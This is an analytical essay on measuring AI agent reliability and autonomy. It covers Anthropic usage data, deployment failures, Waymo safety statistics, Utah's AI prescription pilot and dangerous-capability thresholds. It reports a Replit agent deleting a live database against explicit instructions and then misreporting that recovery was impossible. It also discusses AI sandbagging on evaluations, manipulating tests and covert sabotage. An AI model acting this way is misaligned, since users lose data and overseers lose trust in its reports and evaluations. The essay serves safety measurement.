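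On the other hand, OpenAI published results unflattering to its product, such as the 25%, and the staff it interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". The main problem is that outsiders can't regrade the tasks, because the sessions are private. METR had unusual access to a competitor's records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discussed in a later section, but could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

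The two companies' figures can't be compared either. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate among tasks that people chose to delegate, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work, so either number could rise while the other fell.

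### How much freedom users give an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) also studies the company's customers. It draws on sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which the company can follow from start to finish. It also uses a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their own products. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept staff from reading them.

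The median Claude Code turn, meaning the time it worked before stopping, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. This increase was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so it probably came partly from users becoming more trusting or more ambitious.

By default, Claude Code users have to approve each action. New users switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

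That interpretation is plausible. On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, such users have moved from level 5, where the system acts once a person approves, to around level 6 or 7. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how many of Claude's errors users catch. They may have left the other 91% of turns alone because the work was fine, or because they didn't notice its problems. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only about a third of the interruptions. They also interrupted because Claude was slow, or because they had enough help and wanted to carry on alone.

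Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. These pauses are useful for selective automation if they come at the right moments, but the logs don't show whether they do.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, far longer than even the longest turns in Claude Code. But Anthropic acknowledges that the two can't be compared directly, because the horizon is based on how long tasks take people, while a turn is measured by how long the agent runs. A 50% success rate also doesn't justify letting an agent change a live system unsupervised.

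### Risk and autonomy

For each tool call in the API sample, Claude scored the risk and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10. Anthropic then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. These are some of the groups it lists as having high risk or high autonomy:

| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
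| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that a computer system is running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

On Anthropic's list, people seem to give agents less freedom where mistakes are more serious, but this may be a result of how Anthropic chose the groups. It picked some for high risk and others for high autonomy, which would tend to produce this pattern even if risk and autonomy were unrelated. Across all the groups, risk was mostly low while autonomy varied widely, and few groups scored high on both. The riskiest group on the list, which involved hiding a means of stealing access keys in software, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests.

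The scores are rough, too. Trading cryptocurrency was scored as half as risky as looking up a medical record. That is odd, although the trades may have been simulated, and Claude couldn't always tell. Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions with each other.

A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. One reason for the difference is that approving several hundred steps one at a time is impractical, so people may check agents' work least on the tasks where agents are most likely to fail.

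80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Claude tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true share is probably below 73%. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 0.8% is a share of actions, and an agent may take dozens of actions in one task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 50 tool calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one. But they are surely concentrated in certain applications, with very few in programming and many in customer service. Programming made up nearly half of the sample, so the average is a poor guide to how often an agent that answers customers' emails takes irreversible actions.

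The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and people's habits have probably changed since. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### Sorting conversations into automation and assistance

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for, covers much more than programming. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task or only passes back results such as error messages. A conversation counts as augmentation if the user learns something, works on a task with Claude in several rounds, or asks for feedback.

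Anthropic reports that in data from November 2025, augmentation made up just over half of the conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, while automation dominated in the API. This fits the way programs use the API, since they usually send a request and accept the response.

The index's "automation" is broader than the strict definition, however, because the label describes only the conversation, not whether anyone checked the output before it took effect. Suppose a hospital translator pastes a discharge sheet into Claude, asks for a Spanish version and closes the window. The index would count this as automation even if the translator then spent ten minutes correcting the Spanish in another program.

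For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude a fixed set of questions about each anonymised transcript, including whether Claude had done the task successfully. In the API data, success fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, it fell to 50% at about 19 hours. The same family of models therefore seems to manage tasks more than five times as long in conversation. A likely reason is that people in a chat break the work into pieces and correct mistakes as they go. They may also give up early on tasks that go badly, or never bring them to Claude. The API figure is the better measure of what Claude could do by itself, but both figures rely on Claude's assessment of its own work.

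In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) added a classifier that labels what each conversation produces, and reported on the API separately from chat and Cowork (its agent for office work). Respondents to a user survey it launched in April reported that AI could do a larger share of their work than the usage data for their occupations suggests. They may be too optimistic, but many tasks AI could do may also be missing from the logs.

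### What the logs leave out

A log contains only the tasks that somebody handed over, and people tend to hand over what they expect to go well. Suppose the hospital's translators give the AI the three quarters of discharge sheets that look routine, and it gets 95% of them right. On the difficult quarter, which they keep, it would get 60% right. The log shows a success rate of 95%, but a manager who automated everything on the strength of it would get 86%. (The national survey of workers described earlier at least included people who use no AI.)

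Delegation can also hide progress, for much the same reason that Epoch AI's test can. As a model improves, users give it harder work, so its recorded success rate may hardly change.

Unnoticed errors are harder to handle because they appear in the log as successes. A user reads the Spanish sheet about the plaster cast, finds it fluent, misses a translation error, thanks the model and leaves. A classifier reading the transcript would find no sign of failure unless it compared the two texts sentence by sentence. Suppose the AI gets 3% of sheets wrong and users notice a third of the errors, which is about the doctors' catch rate in the CORA trial. The log would then show a success rate of 99%, just above the hospital's break-even rate of 98.96%, while the true rate of 97% would be well below it.

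An organisation can fix much of this with its own records. It can have experts grade a random sample of outputs, including those nobody complained about, as Cho and Sun did with financial questions. It can also run the AI on some of the tasks that people still do and compare its results with theirs, without putting the AI's results to use. Both methods cost money and require access to the work itself, which AI companies often lack. Anthropic, for example, can't see whether a customer's staff review an agent's output after it leaves the API.

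### When the setting changed

Some failures become public, usually because they were expensive or embarrassing. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the consequences of errors explain much of why agents work well in some uses and not in others. He finds tools that research a question and write a report more useful than an agent that shops on the web. A user can easily ignore a bad paragraph in a report but has to return a wrong purchase. Three well-known cases support his argument.

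In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose product lets people write programs by describing them. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no more changes. It also told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored.

The agent had seemed good at making prototypes, where a mistake loses a few minutes of work and the user can start again. By the time of the deletion, it had access to real data, protected only by an instruction that it could ignore. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced two measures that would change what the agent could do without requiring a better model. The company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, and it would add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting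 it touch the code.

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. The news site The Markup reported in March 2024 that the chatbot wrongly told employers they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips, and wrongly told shops they could legally refuse cash. When ten of the site's staff asked whether landlords had to accept tenants with housing vouchers, the chatbot wrongly told all ten that landlords didn't. Asking twice would not have helped, because the chatbot, like agent B in the earlier example, failed on the same question every time.

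Chatbots of that generation were popular for drafting and summarising, where the user usually knows enough to spot a mistake. People ask the city about the law because they don't know it, so they are less likely to notice a wrong answer. They also have more reason than usual to trust the answer, since it comes from the government's own website. Much of the harm falls on other people, such as waiters and tenants, who never see the conversation and so can't object to it. The city kept the chatbot running and strengthened its warnings, which left the checking to users who didn't know the law.

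In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, and that they got their problems solved in under two minutes instead of 11. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human.

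Klarna's averages probably came mostly from simple questions, such as when a payment is due. Errors in those chats do little harm, because the customer can look at the bill or ask again. A customer who disputes a charge or can't pay needs somebody with the judgement and authority to make an exception. If that conversation goes badly, Klarna may lose the customer for good, which the length of a chat doesn't measure. The AI continued to answer most enquiries after the hiring, though news reports often presented the hiring as proof that the automation had failed. Klarna had moved from nearly full automation towards selective automation, with the customer deciding which cases go to a person.

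Cases like these are good evidence of how severe a failure can be, because the consequences are known in detail, but they provide very little evidence of how often such failures happen. Lemkin's lost database became news because he was describing his project in public, day by day, while a sentence missing from a discharge sheet would probably never make the news. Nobody outside Replit knows how many other users gave an agent the same access and had no trouble, or lost something and kept quiet.

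In the cost model, a public failure helps to estimate L, the cost of an error, but not e, the error rate. Suppose losing a customer database costs a company $1 million. If agents with access to live data lose one once in ten million sessions, the risk adds ten cents to the cost of each session, which most companies would accept. If they lose one once in ten thousand sessions, it adds $100. Replit didn't need to know the rate, because keeping test and live data apart costs little and protects users either way. But a company whose agent has to work on live data does need to know it, and would need records of many uneventful sessions to estimate it.

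## Records from driverless cars and autonomous medical systems

Driverless cars have the largest record of AI acting alone in a job where a mistake can kill someone. By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is enough to answer some safety questions with confidence, but barely enough to start answering questions about deaths.

### What a clean record can prove

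The 3/n rule from the section on error costs limits what a clean record can prove. If a system's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Supporting "below 1%" takes 300 trials without a failure, and supporting "below 1 in 100,000" takes 300,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). After 60 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 5%. If there is one failure, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so supporting "below 1%" takes about 470 trials.

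In 2016, *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* recounts, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

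*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that driverless cars would have to drive 5 billion miles to show that they are 20% safer than human drivers. Over that distance, there would be about 55 deaths with human drivers and about 44 with driverless cars. In a smaller sample, chance could easily produce such a gap. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety.

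Milder crashes are far more common, so studying them takes less driving. The next table applies the 3/n rule to four outcomes. The first three human rates are Waymo's benchmarks for the places where it operates, and the last is RAND's national figure. The final column uses Waymo's current pace of about 4 million miles a week, reported in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

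| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate | Time at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1–2 days |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3 days |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 4 weeks |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 16 months |

### Waymo's crashes compared with people's

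These are Waymo's results up to June 2026. They include crashes that other drivers caused.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police reports and mileage data from the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile. They also raise the human count of injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, drivers never report 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would be 74% below the human rate instead of 82%.

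They also count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, because a collision between two cars belongs in the record of both. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing crashes by total mileage makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The 95% figure for serious injuries comes from very few events. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars were in three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report in time, so a few may be missing, but even ten serious crashes would be 83% fewer than the 58 expected. RAND's estimate of billions of miles was for detecting a small improvement, and a reduction this large takes far fewer miles to detect.

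Results for single cities can be much less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo staff. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles. The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger. Companies have had to report even trivial contacts, which people rarely report. So the three researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would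 have called the police. They answered yes or possibly for 22% of the crashes.

Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of this kind. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human drivers' rate, but this is based on two crashes.

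The two analyses use very different injury crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues covered the whole urban area and didn't give more weight to the streets Waymo uses or add unreported crashes. With benchmarks this far apart, the percentage reduction depends a lot on which one is used, but Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is below both and about half the lower one.

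### Objections to the comparison

The human averages include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating those averages doesn't make a car "safe". It doesn't settle the break-even question either, because a robotaxi often replaces a professional driver, who may crash less. Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare its cars with professional drivers.

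A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans estimated that Waymo's rate of deadly or serious crashes is 1.5 times that of New York City's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that one incident makes up a third of the evidence. If the comparison rests on three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Waymo's driverless miles also come from cities other than New York.

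The newer age of Waymo's cars also seems to explain little of their lower injury rate. In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Empty cars may explain more, because nobody was in the Waymo in almost half of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so there were fewer people to hurt. But an airbag deploys whether or not the seat is occupied, and crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell, by 82%.

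It is still unclear how Waymo compares with human drivers on deaths, which it doesn't yet report as a separate category. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that Waymo was no worse. The safety researcher Philip Koopman made this objection when Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, and estimated that it might need 20 years without a death (Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*). His objection still holds, although Waymo has since grown so fast that the 20-year estimate is out of date.

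Because there are so few deaths, the rule for counting them also matters. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)). A rule that ignores fault counts his death against Waymo.

Waymo's results don't apply to other companies. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, but most of its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

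### The operating domain

A driverless car's operating domain is the set of roads, places, weather and speeds for which its system is approved. Waymo's crash rates come from surface streets in and around five cities that get hardly any snow, so they can't be used to predict how the cars would do in Boston in January. They also exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison.

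On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to further restrict its cars from driving in conditions where faster roads might be flooded. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes this as an interim remedy while Waymo worked on a final one. Waymo could change what its AI was allowed to do much faster than it could improve the AI, as Replit could after its agent deleted a database.

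In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed freeway ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)).

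The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, which is a problem when seven cars make the same mistake on one day. Human drivers have different weaknesses, but Waymo's cars share much of their software, so a new arrangement of cones can cause many of them to fail at once. A clean record from before that arrangement appeared is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the mileage suggests.

Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour inside the domain. Waymos in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. Waymo said its corrective software was in place by 17 November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the software had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so this behaviour had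 not affected the crash rates.

### Medical systems that act without a clinician

In medicine, approval has usually followed a trial. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist's review. It is for adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it recommends either referral to a specialist or a repeat test in 12 months. In a trial with 900 patients, it identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 89.5% of the rest. The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

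A system that misses one in eight cases of diabetic eye disease can be good enough for screening because the disease usually develops slowly, so next year's test can catch a missed case, and because many people with diabetes don't get regular eye examinations. The same miss rate would be too high for many other medical uses.

Utah is gathering much of its evidence on AI prescription renewals while the system is in use. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and depression (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026)). State and federal laws don't allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

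The AI may only renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription, for up to 90 days. It may not start or change a treatment or prescribe controlled substances. It checks the patient's history, asks questions, and passes doubtful cases to a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a doctor.

Human review of the prescriptions that AI renews in Utah shrinks in stages. According to Healthesystems, doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then a third phase begins. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports instead that the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug are reviewed. The difference is important because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one patient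 per drug.

In the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). Before the launch, the company had reported that its AI matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, according to the website techdatorom. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the 91% comes from the work the AI would actually do.

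If the doctors were right whenever they disagreed with the AI, then without their review it would have sent out an unsuitable renewal for about 6.5% of all requests. Those renewals wouldn't necessarily have harmed patients, since a doctor may only have wanted a blood test first, and two doctors would sometimes disagree as well. There is no figure for how often doctors renew prescriptions that they shouldn't. The AI's true error rate could also be higher than 6.5%, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and were checking a recommendation instead of deciding from scratch. The state has begun an independent review.

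The American College of Physicians (ACP) has a different objection, which is that a doctor may discover that a patient is getting worse when the patient requests a refill. If so, the AI could renew every prescription correctly and still not do the doctor's whole task.

In March, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme. In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though the company expected to end these reviews soon (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). The pilot was therefore still assistance by the strict definition, and its results did not measure how renewals go when no doctor looks at them first. By October, the experiment included three more AI pilots (Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

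### Starting small

For both driverless cars and autonomous prescribing, only wide use produces enough data to show that serious failures are rare, but wide use is hard to justify before that is known. Companies and regulators therefore expand use in steps, so that any failures they can't yet rule out would affect few people.

| Stage | What the results support, or would support | What remains unproved |
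|---|---|---|
| Waymo's first million driverless miles | Two crashes of a kind people would report to the police, so no very large increase | Whether the cars crash less than people |
| Waymo at 7.1 million miles | 85% fewer injury crashes | Serious injuries, since people would have had only one or two such crashes |
| Waymo at 271 million miles | 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries | Deaths, freeways and snow |
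| Utah's first 250 patients, reviewed beforehand | An error rate below 1.2%, if there are no errors | What happens without a doctor's check |
| Utah's next 1,000 patients, reviewed afterwards | An error rate below 0.24%, if there are still no errors | Rare but serious harm |

The early Waymo results come from Waymo (2023) and from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Two crashes in a million miles is below the human rate of about four, but chance could produce that result even if Waymo's true rate were seven. In Utah, if one prescription renewal in 100,000 did serious harm, there would be about a 1% chance of seeing a case among the first 1,250 patients.

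At each stage, someone therefore has to infer rare failures from common ones. A car that seldom has minor crashes probably has few fatal ones. Waymo also uses simulations, in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but a simulation contains only the situations that somebody thought to include, and the flooded road and the cones were unexpected.

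A narrow domain makes the inference safer by excluding most unfamiliar situations, and a fallback limits the damage when one still occurs. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for information, and Doctronic's system passed 28% of its cases to doctors. Fallbacks also need testing. In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, dragging her underneath. Cruise ended its driverless service that month.

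Changes to the system also weaken the evidence. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software, because no single version has driven far enough for a comparison of serious crashes. A hospital that replaces its translation model twice a year has the same problem, with a much smaller sample. It could keep grading a random share of the translated sheets after each change, and return to reviewing all of them whenever errors increased.

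Waiting for better evidence also leads to avoidable deaths if the machine is already safer than people. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument depends on the cars being at least slightly safer from the start, and the first million miles are too few to establish that.

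## Tests for dangerous uses, where occasional success can be enough

Although a translation model that got only 5% of discharge sheets right would be useless to the hospital, a model that succeeded in 5% of its attempts to break into a computer network could be very useful to a criminal. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 (pass@50) is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

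The hospital's tests have to establish a lower bound, showing that the success rate is at least 98.96%. To reassure people worried about break-ins, tests have to establish an upper bound instead, showing that the success rate is at most some very small figure.

The cost model is very different for an attacker. Suppose each attempt costs $100 and a success is worth $100,000. If failures cost nothing extra, attacking is profitable on average whenever the success rate is above 0.1%.

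The 92% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. If the model can always break into 5% of networks and never into the rest, 50 attempts on one bank's network have only a 5% chance of success. A criminal who doesn't care who the victim is can try 50 different networks, and the chance of breaking into at least one is again about 92%. A failed attempt can also lower the chance of success on the next one by alerting the defenders, or raise it by teaching the attacker something.

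Attackers have put up with errors in at least one real case. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude's output sometimes included made-up login details or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check it. They still used Claude, presumably because a wrong answer lost them little more than the time spent checking it.

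Some harmful projects leave less room for failure. Each attempt to make a biological weapon could take weeks, use scarce materials, and get the people involved arrested. An AI that tried to sabotage its developer's work would usually have to go unnoticed every time. For threats like these, reliability matters to the attacker too, so a 5% success rate is less alarming.

### Testing for an upper bound

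A model that fails every test attack may still succeed for an attacker who tries repeatedly. If it fails 50 out of 50, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 6% on its success rate. At 6%, an attacker who also made 50 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this attacker's chance is below 1%, testers would need about 15,000 independent failures in a row.

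Testers therefore also use easier tasks, on the reasoning that a model that can't do those can't carry out the attack. They still have to make sure that the model is doing its best. A protocol that METR published in 2024 for testing dangerous autonomy sets out how:

- **Preparation:** The testers train the model further, improve its instructions and build it better tools, until another team couldn't quickly and predictably get more out of it.
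- **Budget:** The model may spend at least twice what human labour on the task would cost.
- **Repetition:** If the 95% confidence interval for the model's score includes the danger threshold, the testers run all the tasks again or treat the model as being over the threshold.
- **Failures:** Someone reads the record of each failed run to check that the task, the scoring or the software wasn't at fault.
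- **Margin:** The testers adjust the score for improvements that others could make later.

A company testing a model for its own use can skip much of this. A broken task that makes the model look less capable than it is will make the company too cautious about using it, whereas in a test for danger the same error makes the model seem safer than it is.

Unlike the cheating described earlier, deliberate underperformance makes a score too low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Some of METR's checks could also help detect underperformance. For example, its protocol has testers confirm that success approaches 100% as tasks get easier, and a model that failed easy tasks but passed harder ones of the same kind would deserve a closer look. Consistent underperformance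 would be harder to detect.

METR also proposed a conservative limit in 2024. If a model's score corresponded to tasks of less than an hour, METR considered it unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. The best models are now far past that limit, so developers can no longer use it to show that these models are safe, although exceeding it doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

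In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's description gives no success rate, which makes sense if occasional success is enough.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

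AI research can also tolerate many failures. If an agent tries a hundred ways to speed up a training run and three work, the researchers keep the three. OpenAI's agents, working without help, finish fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they are given. That would be a poor record for a system nobody checks, but the agents could still speed up research a good deal. The worry is that AI could then improve so quickly that other dangers, such as help with weapons, arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

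The three leading American developers have each set thresholds for dangerous uses. The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

| Developer | Threshold | What is measured | What crossing it triggers |
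|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Ability to replace staff, or the pace of progress | Ambitious security projects, full logging of AI development, and a risk report with outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Help to researchers | Stronger security |
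| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Research ability, or time per generation | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Pace of progress | Security at level 3 of 5 on a scale from RAND |
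| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Ability to replace staff | Security at level 4 |

Doubling the rate of progress would meet the main condition of Anthropic's threshold and arguably cross Google DeepMind's first one. It would be well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" level, though AI would presumably be helping researchers enough to reach "High".

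Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years of progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms each normally improve AI by a factor of 3 per year, AI improves ninefold in a normal year and would improve 81-fold in a year of doubled progress. The baseline is the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research, and progress must also be twice what Anthropic would otherwise expect. It only has to be plausible that automation is substantially responsible for the doubling.

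Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically trigger a pause at Anthropic. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic does promise to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

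### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

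Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. That range is a judgement, although Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a confidence interval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

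| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval, counting only uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the other assumptions fit the data about equally well. The 1.4 could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent speed-up look too large. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the released models could explain the rise as a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, but the later unreleased models make a lasting change more likely.

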